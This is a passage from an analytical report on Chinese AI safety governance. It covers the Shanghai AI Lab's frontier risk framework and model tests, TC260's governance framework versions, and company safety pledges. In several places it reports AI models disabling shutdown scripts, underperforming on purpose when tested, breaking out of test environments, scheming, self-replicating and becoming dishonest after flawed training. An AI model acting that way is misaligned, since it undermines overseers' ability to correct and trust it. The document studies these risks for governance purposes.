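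The emphasis on access also fits what most governments were asking for. Graylin and colleagues report that in more than 1,500 submissions to the UN's Geneva dialogue, governments gave priority to building capacity, while most non-governmental groups put safety first. Johanna Costigan, an editor at DigiChina, observed that policymakers in Washington would dismiss Xi's lines about the diversity of civilisations but were not his audience. China continued the effort in August, when an American press-release service distributed Global Times' *China advances global AI governance on all fronts* (2026), which opens with the questions from Xi's speech.

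Part of the speech was nonetheless about the United States. Xi objected to "overstretching" national security in AI, though he did not name the US. *Xi offers AI olive branch to the world* (Ng and Chan, 2026), an Associated Press report, includes the objection in its first sentence, and DW considered the challenge to American dominance unmistakable. Both this complaint and the offer to developing countries present China as the power that shares technology and the US as the one that withholds it.

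The two messages could conflict over open-source models. These models are China's most attractive offer to poorer countries, but nobody can recall a dangerous one after its release. Reuters and the Financial Times reported in July 2026 that the authorities were considering tighter export controls on advanced models, although the heads of Chinese laboratories told Graylin that they had felt no official pressure to stop releasing theirs. Such controls would lose China customers and goodwill among the governments it had gathered in Shanghai. If officials imposed them because a model had failed a safety test, and published the result, that would be evidence that China was willing to accept those losses for safety. Neither the Action Plan nor WAICO provides such evidence. Arcesati cautions that the reported plans may have more to do with keeping Chinese know-how from leaking abroad.

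## The Shanghai AI Lab's framework for managing frontier AI risks, July 2025

The thresholds missing from the Action Plan appeared in another document released around the same conference. In a keynote at WAIC, Zhou Bowen, the director of the Shanghai AI Lab, announced a group of safety projects called SafeWork. One of them was the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, which the lab had written with Concordia AI. The framework is a guideline for developers of general-purpose models and covers six stages: identifying risks, setting thresholds, analysing a model, evaluating the result, reducing the risk, and governing the whole process.

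### Yellow lines, red lines and three zones

A red line is an outcome that nobody should accept, and a yellow line is an early warning that a model is getting close to one. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) quotes a red line for biology: "lowering barriers to acquiring and proliferating harmful biological agents".

The lines sort models into three zones. Developers can release a green-zone model for routine use and keep monitoring it. They should strengthen the safeguards on a yellow-zone model and control its deployment. They should suspend development of a red-zone model, its deployment, or both until they have reduced the risk. The pledge Chinese companies signed in December 2024 contains no such instruction.

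The framework sets its lines according to three factors, considered together. The deployment environment is the setting in which a model runs, including any oversight. The threat source is whoever or whatever might cause the harm, such as a criminal, a careless operator or the model itself. The enabling capability is what the model must be able to do for the harm to happen. In one of the lab's hacking tests, for instance, the environment is a machine with standard hacking tools and internet access. The threat source is an attacker with some knowledge who wants to exploit known weaknesses faster, and the capability is a mix of security knowledge, reasoning, coding and tool use.

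The lab's English project page, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, lists four risk domains: misuse, loss of control, accidents and systemic risks. Accidents here are mainly failures in critical infrastructure, such as an operator's mistake that sets off a chain of others. The lab's tests covered the other three.

### The tests of 18 models

The lab published its results in a companion report, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), in which none of the 18 models crossed a red line. Eight of the models were Chinese, all from Alibaba or DeepSeek, and the other ten came from Meta, Mistral, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. None was the lab's own, although it develops models too.

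| Area | What the lab looked for | Result, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | Solving hacking puzzles; carrying out attacks without human help | No model crossed the yellow line |
| Biological and chemical risks | Hazardous knowledge; ability to find errors in laboratory protocols | The lab could not rule out that most models were in the yellow zone |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Changing the opinions of people or other models | Most models in the yellow zone |
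| Strategic deception and scheming | Dishonesty under pressure; deliberate underperformance in tests | Most in the green zone, some reasoning models in the yellow |
| Uncontrolled AI research and development | Appearing to share the developers' goals while pursuing others | No model crossed the yellow line |
| Self-replication | Copying itself to other machines without supervision | Most in the green zone, some reasoning models in the yellow |
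| Collusion | Several AI agents committing fraud together | No zone assigned |

The lab tested the models' hacking ability with CyBench, a set of 40 tasks from professional competitions in which a player breaks into a system to find a hidden piece of text. DeepSeek-R1 did best, solving 25% of the tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o4-mini each solved 22.5%, while the smallest Llama and Qwen models solved none. Reasoning step by step before answering raised one Qwen model's score from 5% to 17.5%.

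The models had three chances to submit an answer, but 83 of the 90 successes came on the first try, so a model that started with a wrong answer rarely corrected itself. Most of the tasks they solved had taken the fastest human team under 11 minutes. The two exceptions had taken human teams 42 and 132 minutes.

These scores probably understate what the models could do. The lab stopped each attempt after 30 messages, or about 15 rounds of acting and seeing the result, and ran each task only once. A determined attacker would allow longer attempts and more of them. The finding that no model had crossed the yellow line for cyber offence therefore depends partly on these limits, and it applies only to models available by 10 July 2025.

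The "safety score" for this test is also hard to interpret, because it is one minus the share of puzzles solved. Two models that solve the same share get the same score, even if only one of them would help attack a real company. The lab reports that more capable models are less safe on this measure, which is close to what one would expect given how it defined safety.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) updated the tests in version 1.5 of *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, dated 15 February 2026. They tested 13 newer models, eight of them Chinese. This time the Chinese models came from six companies: Alibaba, ByteDance, MiniMax, Moonshot, Tencent and Zhipu, with none from DeepSeek. The update covers five of the seven areas, leaving out collusion and biological and chemical risks. The lack of biological and chemical tests is a significant gap, since the lab had said in July 2025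 that it needed to examine those risks in more depth.

For cyber offence, the researchers added 17 scenarios to their own test of complete attacks, bringing it to 32. They found that newer reasoning models were considerably more persuasive than earlier ones, and that training a model on data with only 1–5% flawed content could make it dishonest about unrelated subjects. Among the remedies they tested, a training method made models change their opinions up to 62.36% less under persuasion, but written safety reminders gave only superficial protection against agents that picked up unsafe habits from their own memory and tools.

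Unlike the July table, the overview table in version 1.5 does not give a risk zone for each test. This makes the update more useful to researchers but less useful to a developer deciding whether to release a model.

### What came from abroad

Western companies used red lines before the Shanghai AI Lab did. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) describes red lines, and a duty to pause when a system crosses one, as usual parts of safety frameworks. Concordia AI, which knows the foreign frameworks well, wrote that the Shanghai framework resembled them. The framework's sequence of stages is weaker evidence of copying, because the lab could have adapted it from similar sequences in international risk management standards.

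The Shanghai framework's list of risks also overlaps with those in foreign frameworks. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, most frontier safety frameworks focus on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, cyberattacks and advanced autonomous behaviour. Several developers added manipulation, misalignment or self-replication during 2025. The Shanghai framework already included these in July, so it may have covered some of them before its foreign counterparts did.

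The citations in the technical report support the same conclusion as the structure. The report cites Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and METR, an American organisation that tests AI models, when it introduces the idea of frontier risk. It takes from Google the distinction between a model that helps a human attacker and one that attacks alone. For biology, the framework prescribes two American tests, WMDP-Bio and LAB-Bench.

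The lab also ran its hacking puzzles and general tests of AI agents in Inspect, the free testing software developed by the UK's AI safety institute. For coding, mathematics and knowledge, it used OpenCompass, a Chinese system. Its use of Inspect meant that a Chinese lab was measuring dangerous abilities with the same software as a Western government, and it makes the results easier for foreign testers to check. It is not evidence of a relationship with the British institute, because anyone can download the software.

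The report lacks much of what one would expect from a purely domestic document. Its seven test areas leave out politically sensitive content and slander against the Party, which appear in other Chinese evaluations. Its concern with "societal stability" sounds like Chinese official language, but it is one phrase in a long introduction. The analysis of environment, threat source and capability doesn't obviously come from any single foreign company's framework, although "threat source" has long been a standard term in American guidance on computer security.

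### The 45-degree law

The most visibly Chinese part of the framework is Zhou Bowen's "45-degree law", which he first presented at WAIC in July 2024. On a graph with AI capability on the horizontal axis and safety on the vertical, equal progress in both follows a line at 45 degrees. *Towards AI-45° Law* (Yang, Lu and colleagues, 2024) argues that real progress falls well below that line because capability is improving much faster than safety, and calls the result "crippled AI".

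The 45-degree law is too imprecise for developers to use in judging whether a particular model is safe enough. Yang and colleagues propose no common unit for the two axes, and the angle of a line on a graph depends on the units. They also allow some departure from 45 degrees without specifying how much. Developers therefore have to rely on the yellow and red lines to make that judgment.

The framework acknowledges that its red lines follow a list from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which Andrew Yao co-founded. That list covers autonomous replication or improvement, power-seeking, help with weapons, cyberattacks and deception. All except power-seeking have a close equivalent among the lab's seven test areas. The framework describes its yellow line as meant to "complement and extend" existing policies such as Anthropic's.

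Chinese scientists had a large part in the international group that wrote the red lines, so the list is not simply a foreign import. The yellow line is closer to ordinary borrowing. Zhou's law added a slogan that fits the Party's habit of pairing development with *anquan*, and it has been useful at home. At CnAISDA's plenary in 2025, Huo Fupeng of the planning agency cited the law as a leading domestic example of thinking about frontier safety. The law gives mostly shared or foreign ideas a Chinese name, which is consistent with Singer's argument about domestic labels.

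### Was the release meant for foreigners?

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) submitted the companion report to arXiv, a website where researchers post papers, on 22 July and revised it on 26 July, the day WAIC opened. They had stopped adding models on 10 July, which left 12 days to finish a report of about 90 pages. They were evidently working to a deadline, most likely the conference.

The lab had access to foreign specialists through the International Dialogues, which met in Shanghai from 22 to 25 July, and its researchers signed the resulting statement with Hinton and Bengio. But Zhou announced the framework at a plenary that the lab organised with a Shanghai district government. A vice minister of science and a vice mayor also spoke there, and the lab had good reasons to impress them as well.

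The report's use of English is hardly evidence that it was written for foreign audiences. English is the default language of machine-learning research, and Chinese researchers use it on arXiv for papers about mathematics or coding that have no diplomatic purpose. The paper on the 45-degree law is also in English, and it is dated 24 December 2024, when no international summit was near. A technical report in Chinese alone would have been more surprising, since it would not have reached most of the people who might cite it.

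The timing of version 1.5 is ambiguous in the same way. The lab released it one day before India's AI Impact Summit opened in New Delhi, which looks like an attempt to reach foreigners. But that was also two days before the Chinese New Year, and researchers in China want to finish their work before the holiday.

The results are slightly better evidence. The lab named every model, whereas CAICT had withheld the names in its 2024 tests. The lab also reported that a DeepSeek model was the most successful at hacking, which a document written only to reassure foreigners would probably not have highlighted. But a high score also advertises the model's capability.

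### What the tests cost and whom they bind

The cost of the tests does not seem to be public, but it can be roughly estimated. The 2025 report has more than 20 authors. If 20 people worked on it for three months at $5,000 a month each, their time cost $300,000. The lab ran most of the open models on eight Nvidia A100 chips, and renting those for the whole period at $2 an hour each would add about $35,000. The total is about $335,000, before fees for using commercial models. That is roughly 90 times the cost of a declaration, if one person could draft one in three weeks on the same pay, but less than 1% of the British safety institute's annual budget.

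By Spence's reasoning, the tests are good evidence of sincerity only if they would burden an insincere lab more than a sincere one, and they probably would not. The lab employs safety researchers anyway, and those researchers gain publications from the tests whether or not its leaders fear catastrophic risks. The money is also a sunk cost. Repeating the tests in 2026 is a better sign of real interest than the first round, because the lab kept paying for them after the novelty had worn off.

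The framework's requirements are not binding. The lab tested models already in use and had no power to make their developers withdraw them. On persuasion, most of the 18 models were in the yellow zone, where the framework requires controlled deployment, but anyone could already download 13 of the 18, so nobody could control how those 13 were deployed.

### Who has adopted it

The framework would bind a developer that promised to apply it to its own models before release, but no company seems to have made that promise for version 1.0. Zhou's page at Tsinghua University credits the technical report to Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025) and includes a note that international AI safety institutions have adopted it, but doesn't name any.

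The best evidence of uptake is more recent. Concordia AI and the lab issued version 2.0 of the framework in July 2026, and in November *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev et al., 2026) adapted it for models that anyone can download. Five of the paper's contributors work for Concordia AI and three for Z.AI, the name Zhipu now uses internationally. Zhipu, the framework's first known corporate partner, had already accepted thresholds by signing the Seoul Commitments.

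The adaptation addresses a serious weakness in version 2.0. That version's measures for yellow-zone models include checking users' identities, filtering the model's inputs and outputs, and overseeing where people deploy it. Tse and colleagues point out that all of these depend on the developer controlling access, which it can no longer do once it publishes the model. Version 2.0 therefore suited companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic better than the many Chinese developers that publish their models. This is what one would expect if the framework had started from Western practice and was later adjusted to Chinese conditions.

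Tse and colleagues add a fourth factor, societal resilience, which is how well a society can withstand the harm and recover from it. They recommend testing a model after trying to remove its safeguards, and setting lower limits for a published model than for one the developer controls, because a skilled group can remove the safeguards and pass the model to people who couldn't have done so themselves. A model that crosses a red line should not be released until its developer has evaluated it again. The document leaves out loss of control, on the grounds that there is no substantial evidence that publishing a model makes that risk worse.

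It also recommends lighter measures for models well behind the best closed ones, since such models add little to what an attacker can already get elsewhere. The argument is reasonable, but it also suits a company like Z.AI, which publishes its models and competes with closed American ones.

Z.AI helped to write this guidance without promising to follow it, but its conduct is a little more encouraging. When it released its GLM-5.3 model in August 2026, it cited the risk of misuse, let selected security partners evaluate the model first, and published the full model only later. This account comes from a document that Z.AI co-wrote, which cites the company's own post on X. Staged releases are also common for commercial reasons, but holding back a finished model still requires a company to give something up, unlike signing a pledge.

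Concordia AI co-wrote both versions of the framework and the guidance for open models, and its staff contributed to the 2025 tests. It also publishes a newsletter that is one of the main English-language sources on Chinese AI safety. It has an interest in persuading foreign readers that its work matters, so its description of the framework as China's first comprehensive one deserves some caution. But its reporting isn't uniformly favourable. In the same issue, it called the companies' accounts of their safety practices generic.

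## The national AI Safety Governance Framework, 2024 to 2026

The AI Safety Governance Framework (人工智能安全治理框架) is a useful comparison for the documents released in Paris and at WAIC because a Chinese standards committee issues it at a domestic event. The committee, TC260, sets cybersecurity standards and works under the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. Each of the three versions so far lists AI risks and technical and administrative measures to address them. The framework is nonbinding, but TC260 and the regulators can turn parts of it into binding standards and rules.

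### Release dates

All three versions of the framework came out during China's annual national cybersecurity week, which began in 2014. The 2025 event included a security product exhibition and sub-forums on subjects such as data compliance and protecting government systems.

| Version | Release date | Host city | Diplomatic event soon afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 9 September 2024 | Guangzhou | UN Summit of the Future |
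| 2.0 | 15 September 2025 | Kunming | UN Security Council session on AI |
| 3.0 | 14 September 2026 | Jinan | Xi's visit to the United States |

All three releases fell on a Monday, the second 53 weeks after the first and the third 52 weeks after the second. Xinhua's *China to unveil new version of AI safety governance framework* (2025) announced version 2.0 a week ahead as part of that year's programme.

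The framework's release dates are weak evidence that it was meant as diplomacy, because the UN General Assembly opens every September and anything TC260 publishes during cybersecurity week will come out shortly before it. China's foreign minister spoke at the UN summit 14 days after the release of version 1.0, and a vice minister addressed the Security Council nine days after version 2.0.

Chinese diplomats brought other documents to those UN meetings. In 2024 they presented a plan to help developing countries build AI capacity, as Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China* reported. In 2025 they presented an "AI+ International Cooperation Initiative", which encouraged other countries to follow China's example in spreading AI through the economy. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) contrast the 2025 presentation with the release of version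 2.0 a week earlier at a "thoroughly domestic event". If the CAC had wanted mainly to reach foreign governments, it could have waited a few days and launched the framework in New York.

### Loss of control, weapons and open models

Loss of control was a minor subject in version 1.0. TC260 listed the possibility of AI becoming uncontrollable in the future, but Concordia AI found that the technical measures mostly lacked provisions for frontier risks.

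Version 2.0 added a governing principle on trustworthy use and preventing loss of control. It proposed "circuit breakers" and "one-click control" for extreme situations, and put human control first in an appendix on trustworthy AI. In a commentary on the CAC's website, Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai AI Lab called the new approach a "major leap", China Daily reported. Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, wrote in a Chinese-language explainer that version 2.0 had brought existential risks into policy.

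By 2026, TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* could cite reported cases. A box describes models that changed or disabled a shutdown script to finish a task, deliberately performed worse once they detected that they were being tested, or broke out of a test environment into real outside systems to improve their scores. The framework lists such behaviour alongside hallucination as a defect of the model. Its preface says that AI has begun to show signs of recursive self-improvement, and that people should be vigilant about whether its speed and direction will exceed human control. The Action Plan of July 2025 contains nothing this specific.

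The framework also became more detailed about weapons. Version 1.0 covered the misuse of AI for biological weapons and cyberattacks. Version 2.0 warned of losing control over knowledge of "nuclear, biological, chemical, and missile weapons", which terrorists might obtain through models that look up outside documents while answering. It proposed keeping sensitive data on these subjects out of training. Sheehan and Singer think this may be the Chinese government's most detailed acknowledgement that modern AI training takes in knowledge with military uses.

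The framework also calls for consensus-based guidelines on catastrophic risks, as *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) points out. The call reappears in version 3.0. That version's section on cyberattacks describes attackers who need only give a model instructions in plain language, and agents that begin an attack on their own because it helps them complete a legitimate task.

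The main change on open models came in version 2.0, which Sheehan and Singer call the first authoritative Chinese discussion of the risks these models pose. The framework warns that a flaw in a published model could spread to everything built on it, and that criminals could more easily train "malicious models". As a remedy, it says only that the assessment of such flaws "should be strengthened".

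Version 3.0 of the framework compares open and closed models. Outsiders cannot easily check the safety rules of a closed model, and users cannot adjust them. With an open model, anyone can remove the safeguards, and the developer cannot repair every copy. The comparison is fair, though it also suits China's open-source developers. A document meant to promote their models abroad would probably have left out the drawbacks of open models.

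### What is foreign and what is Chinese

Some of the material on dangerous behaviour comes from abroad. The drafters attribute the cases in version 3.0 to industry reports without naming a model, but the last case closely resembles the July 2026 intrusion by escaped OpenAI agents into Hugging Face, an American site for sharing models. A Reuters report in The Standard, *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, mentions the intrusion. Outlook India's *AI ‘Breaking Loose’*, based on the same report, adds that the Chinese framework covers AI that obtains resources, replicates itself and seeks power. Replication and power-seeking are not purely foreign ideas, since both are among the red lines of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which Andrew Yao co-founded.

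Sheehan and Singer compare the framework to the AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards agency. Both are voluntary guidance that can shape later standards or rules, but Sheehan and Singer expect China to turn its guidance into binding rules much faster than the United States.

Other parts come from Chinese regulation. Version 3.0 describes a successful attack on a model's safeguards as one that makes the model produce "illegal information" (违法信息), a term that in Chinese law includes banned political content. Western developers usually group chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, whereas TC260 lists missiles instead of radiological weapons, as Chinese export controls do.

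TC260 also grades risks differently from Western practice. It considers how intelligent the system is, what people use it for and how widely they use it, whereas frontier safety frameworks focus mostly on whether a model has a dangerous ability, whatever its intended use. Chinese regulators of hospitals or banks can adapt TC260's approach to their own fields, and Sheehan and Singer report that the drafters of version 2.0 asked regulators to do so.

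*중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을*, a commentary on the South Korean news site OhmyNews, argues that American politicians worry about AI escaping human control, while China worries about AI escaping the order of state and society. Version 3.0 of the framework lists threats to ideological security, damage to cultural diversity, and American-style export controls, which the drafters class as a supply-chain risk. An appendix on trustworthy AI includes respect for national sovereignty and a right not to be forced to choose sides. These two principles are of little use to an engineer and make most sense as a message to other governments.

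### Signs of a foreign audience

Other signs suggest that TC260 had foreign readers in mind. The introduction to its *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) presents the framework as a way to implement the Global AI Governance Initiative, China's 2023 diplomatic proposal, and to promote consensus among governments and international organisations. The official announcement of the latest version, 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), also refers to the Initiative.

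A reference to the Initiative can also serve a domestic purpose. Xi announced it, and an agency gains authority at home by presenting its work as carrying out his proposal. The preface to version 3.0 supports this reading. It doesn't mention the Initiative but promises to look for the right answers to four "questions of the times" (时代之问), apparently the four that Global Times quoted from Xi's WAIC speech.

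Xi's speech and the framework share other language. His distinction between inherent and secondary risks was already in version 2.0, though Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* translates the second term as "derivative". TC260 then followed Xi in version 3.0, where the principle on loss of control matches almost clause by clause the passage of his speech that MIRI quotes.

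The English versions are harder to explain if the framework was written for a domestic audience. TC260 supplied an English text of version 1.0, the CAC attached a bilingual text to its announcement of version 2.0, and version 3.0 is a single file with both languages. One would expect this if the framework were a signal to foreigners, but foreign companies that sell AI in China also have a practical reason to read it, since it may show which standards they will have to meet. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, circulated the English text of version 1.0 and outlined version 2.0 in *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*.

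The English text of version 3.0 also does not seem to have been prepared with great care. Its table of contents misspells "management" as "managment", and the same Chinese term (衍生) appears as "secondary" in one chapter and "derivative" in the next.

The publicity was more clearly tailored to foreign readers than the text was. *AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management* (Lin, 2025), an English-language article in the state-run Science and Technology Daily, presented version 2.0 as a contribution to worldwide cooperation. Much of the framework's practical content, however, is guidance for people who develop, deploy, run or use AI systems. Geopolitechs counts more than 30 such measures, including returning a model to an earlier version and checking outside tools for weaknesses.

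State media gave version 3.0 considerable attention in Chinese. The website of *Qiushi*, the Party's main theory journal, carried the announcement the next morning (求是网, *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布*, 2026). State television interviewed experts for a report that the national radio website republished (央广网, *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面*, 2026). One official said that China still lacked regular professional tests for contaminated training data, hidden back doors in open-source components and weak safeguards. A researcher described a system in which companies assess themselves, third parties verify the results and regulators carry out spot checks. Nobody in the report discussed models that deceive their testers or escape human control.

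On 15 September, foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun answered questions about American warnings of AI disaster. He called for safeguards to prevent AI from "getting out of control" and mentioned the new framework, according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings Over Risks* (2026). His emphasis differed from that of the television report, which is weak evidence that officials stress different parts of the framework to different audiences. It is weak because reporters had asked Guo about the dangers of AI.

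### The Xi-Trump summit and the AI talks

Some observers connected version 3.0 to Xi's trip to the United States because it came out shortly before the trip. Concordia AI's brief of 23 September, in the archive of *AI Safety in China*, is titled "What China's new AI safety framework tells us before Xi meets Trump".

The US and Chinese governments held one official round of AI talks, in Geneva in 2024, and then none for two years. AI safety returned to the agenda when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* connects its return with Mythos, a model that the American company Anthropic had withheld from the public so that hackers could not exploit it. AI Safety in China reported that the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said after the summit that talks could begin within four to eight weeks. They had apparently not begun by 10 September, when Thorbecke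 (2026) wrote in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* that they might take place that month.

On Bessent's timetable, a document meant to influence the opening of talks should have been ready by June or July. TC260 released version 3.0 in September, in the week one would have expected from the release dates of the first two versions, even without knowing about the summit. The release date is therefore no evidence that the Chinese government was trying to influence the meeting.

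Officials could still have strengthened the wording with the summit in mind, and no earlier draft has been published that could rule this out. But the principle on preventing loss of control dates from version 2.0, a year earlier, when official talks had stopped and the Trump administration had shown little interest in the subject. Most likely, TC260 kept to its annual schedule and the foreign ministry then used the result.

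ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* reports that China's critics in the United States believe Beijing would use AI talks as a "performative cover" for objecting to export controls. They can point to the Geneva talks, where foreign ministry officials rather than technical experts led the Chinese delegation. Another view is that Beijing used those talks mainly to gather information. The make-up of the delegation only partly fits this view, because diplomats are better placed to learn what Washington intends than how American models work. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, thinks China has little willingness to make and keep robust commitments on AI safety, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI rivalry overshadows push for guardrails at Xi-Trump talks*.

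The framework fits the first suspicion to some extent, because it contains an objection to export controls. But raising that objection alone would not require 26 organisations, the number OhmyNews reports, to write a long technical document with a nine-page appendix on managing AI agents. According to OhmyNews, the appendix covers giving each agent its own identity, limiting its permissions, requiring human approval for risky operations and cancelling its credentials when it goes out of service.

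More plausibly, a Chinese negotiator could cite the third annual edition of the national framework as proof that China is ahead of the US in governing AI. Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* reported in May 2026 that many Chinese experts believe their country already has a fairly comprehensive system for governing AI while the US lacks even a basic federal one, and that some ask why Washington presents itself as the leader on safety. Citing the framework this way would be signalling to a foreign audience, but the CAC and TC260 had domestic reasons to produce it. Geopolitechs suggests, for example, that the annual updates keep the CAC influential at a time when it is in no hurry to issue new binding rules.

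### The same risks in domestic texts

Speeches abroad are weak evidence of whether Chinese leaders are worried about AI safety. According to Concordia AI, Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang told an audience in Davos in January 2025 that a driver cannot accelerate with confidence if the brakes are not under control. A government would send someone to say this whether it was worried or only wanted to look responsible.

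Instructions to officials at home are better evidence of real concern than speeches abroad. A government that was purely signalling would have little reason to include the same risks in domestic instructions, because doing so takes up its regulators' time and may slow down companies it wants to help. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a worried government and a purely signalling one would each mention loss of control abroad 90% of the time. A speech abroad that mentioned it would then not help tell them apart. If the worried government would also mention it in domestic instructions 60% of the time and the other only 20%, one such instruction would lower the probability of pure signalling from 50% to 25%.

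The Third Plenum decision of July 2024 was an instruction of this kind. It called for supervision of AI *anquan* in a passage on public safety that also covers disaster relief, food and drug safety, and biosecurity. On 12 August, in an interview about the decision, the CAC's director, Zhuang Rongwen, said that China would develop standards for safety testing and emergency response. His examples of misuse were leaks of personal data, false information and violations of intellectual property, not weapons or loss of control. TC260 published version 1.0 of the framework four weeks later.

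The Politburo's study session on AI on 25 April 2025 produced similar instructions. Most of the official summary is about technological self-reliance, but it also includes the call for monitoring and emergency response and Xi's statement to the Party's senior leaders that AI should be "safe, reliable and controllable" (安全、可靠、可控). Guo used much of the same language when he answered foreign reporters in September 2026. The leadership publishes summaries of such sessions mainly to tell officials throughout the country what it wants, though Chinese officials know that foreigners read them too.

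In September 2025, TC260 acted on the call for emergency response by issuing guidance for AI service providers. According to AI Safety in China, the guidance sets four levels of severity, and the highest includes large-scale AI misinformation that threatens national security. Companies have to prepare response teams, hold drills and report significant incidents to regulators.

| Domestic text | Main content on AI risk | Loss of control |
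|---|---|---|
| Third Plenum decision, July 2024 | A system to supervise AI *anquan* | Not mentioned |
| Politburo session, April 2025 | Monitoring, warning and emergency response | Only a call for "controllable" AI |
| First national AI security standards, 2025 | Current harms | Not a focus |
| Emergency-response guidance, September 2025 | Harmful content, data leaks, attacks on AI systems | Not mentioned |
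| Revised Cybersecurity Law, October 2025 | Better ethics rules, risk monitoring and oversight | Not mentioned |
| Policy on AI agents, May 2026 | Detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour | "Operational loss of control" |

These texts are good evidence against the idea that China talks about AI risk only to impress foreigners, but they aren't six independent pieces of evidence, because several repeat or carry out the same instructions from above. Officials also turned the instructions into standards, which fits Sheehan and Singer's view of the framework as mainly a domestic roadmap. In January 2025, four months after version 1.0, TC260 drafted a plan of the standards needed to carry out the framework. Some of these, on labelling AI-generated content, have since taken effect. Ten days after version 2.0, the committee invited organisations to help write a formal standard for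 grading risks.

The evidence is weaker for catastrophic risks. Until 2026 these risks were more prominent in the non-binding framework than in the standards and laws that followed it. The first national AI security standards dealt with current harms rather than frontier risks, according to AI Safety in China. The revised Cybersecurity Law created no new obligations for AI developers. The passages on catastrophe may have been partly for show, but a sincere government might have produced the same pattern, because regulators usually write standards first for harms that have already occurred and that they know how to test for.

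Other domestic sources suggest that Chinese officials and analysts take loss of control seriously but do not put it first. AI Safety in China reported that a major state-affiliated think tank ranked it a medium-to-low priority because it was unlikely in the near term. In September 2026 the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, listed six AI risks in the magazine *China Cyberspace* (中国网信), and loss of control was not among them. According to HK01's *國安部長撰文列舉AI「6大風險」 包括影響政治安全及大規模洩密*, the first is political security, and the others are cyberattacks, leaks of secrets, foreign technological monopolies, disruption of social governance and changes in warfare.

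The rules on AI agents are the main sign that this may be changing. The May 2026 policy came from the CAC, the economic planning agency and the industry ministry. It requires developers to get better at detecting and stopping improper behaviour by agents, and gives users the final say over decisions. On 1 September a senior CAC official, Wang Lihong, urged particular vigilance about models that escape their test environments and attack real systems. China has also begun to draft a mandatory national standard for the safety of AI agents, which Brian Tse, the head of Concordia AI, believes would be the world's first. If the final standard requires developers to test whether agents evade shutdown or deceive testers, two risks described in version 3.0, Chinese companies will have to spend money on those risks regardless of foreign attention.

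## What companies pledged and what they have done

China is still drafting its mandatory standard for AI agents, so Chinese developers have made most of their promises about severe risks in voluntary pledges. Outsiders can check four of these promises: a published frontier safety framework, safety test results released with models, a named safety team, and disclosure of the models' limits.

Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI signed both the Seoul Commitments and the AIIA Commitments. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance's cloud business signed only the AIIA text. Only the Seoul text requires a framework, and neither text clearly requires a company to publish test results for each model. A company that tests its models thoroughly and publishes nothing may therefore have kept its promise to AIIA, but outsiders could not confirm it.

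### Frameworks

Seoul signatories had until the Paris summit of February 2025 to publish their frameworks. Eight months later, AI Frontiers reported that none of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled the commitments. It also described global compliance as patchy.

As of November 2026, 21 months after the deadline, none of the three companies appears to have published its own framework still. Zhipu has come closest by helping to write that month's guidance on open models, but it hasn't promised to follow it. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance don't seem to have frameworks either, but they never promised any.

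### Test results

The best figures on published tests come from SemiAnalysis, a Californian research firm. It reviewed 857 models that nine Chinese companies released between 2021 and 15 September 2026, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). The nine include Baidu, Moonshot, StepFun and all the companies above except 01.AI.

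| What SemiAnalysis found | Releases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A safety result for that specific model | 31 | 3.6% |
| Such a result at or before launch | 9 | 1.1% |
| No safety disclosure at all | 813 | 94.9% |

The remaining 13 releases apparently came with some safety information but no result that the researchers could match to a model. For 22 of the 31 releases with a result, the company published it after launch.

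The 3.6% figure probably makes the companies look worse than they are. The period starts in 2021, more than three years before the AIIA Commitments. Chinese developers also release many small variants of the same model, and few people would expect a separate safety report for each. If, for illustration, only 100 of the 857 were flagship models and all 31 results belonged to them, the rate for flagships would be 31%, or 9% at launch. Most flagships would still have no published result, even on this generous assumption.

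### Safety teams and disclosed limits

It is harder to check whether a company has a safety team, because signatories of the AIIA text agree to appoint a leader but don't have to name that person publicly. ByteDance now has a department with "safety" in its name and a known head, though most of the department's reported work is on training data. Tencent's Xuanwu Lab is well known, but for finding software flaws. It is unclear who, if anyone, is responsible for severe AI risks at the other companies.

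Companies disclose more about their models' limits, mainly limits of performance. DeepSeek concedes shortcomings in reasoning and agentic work in its technical paper on its V4 model, according to Chris McGuire in the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*. Zhipu published a coding comparison in which its GLM-5.3 model scored 34.5% at the highest setting and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 39.5%. A developer that wants other researchers to believe its results has good reason to admit such shortcomings, but less reason to explain how easily someone could remove the model's safeguards, the limit that matters most for misuse.

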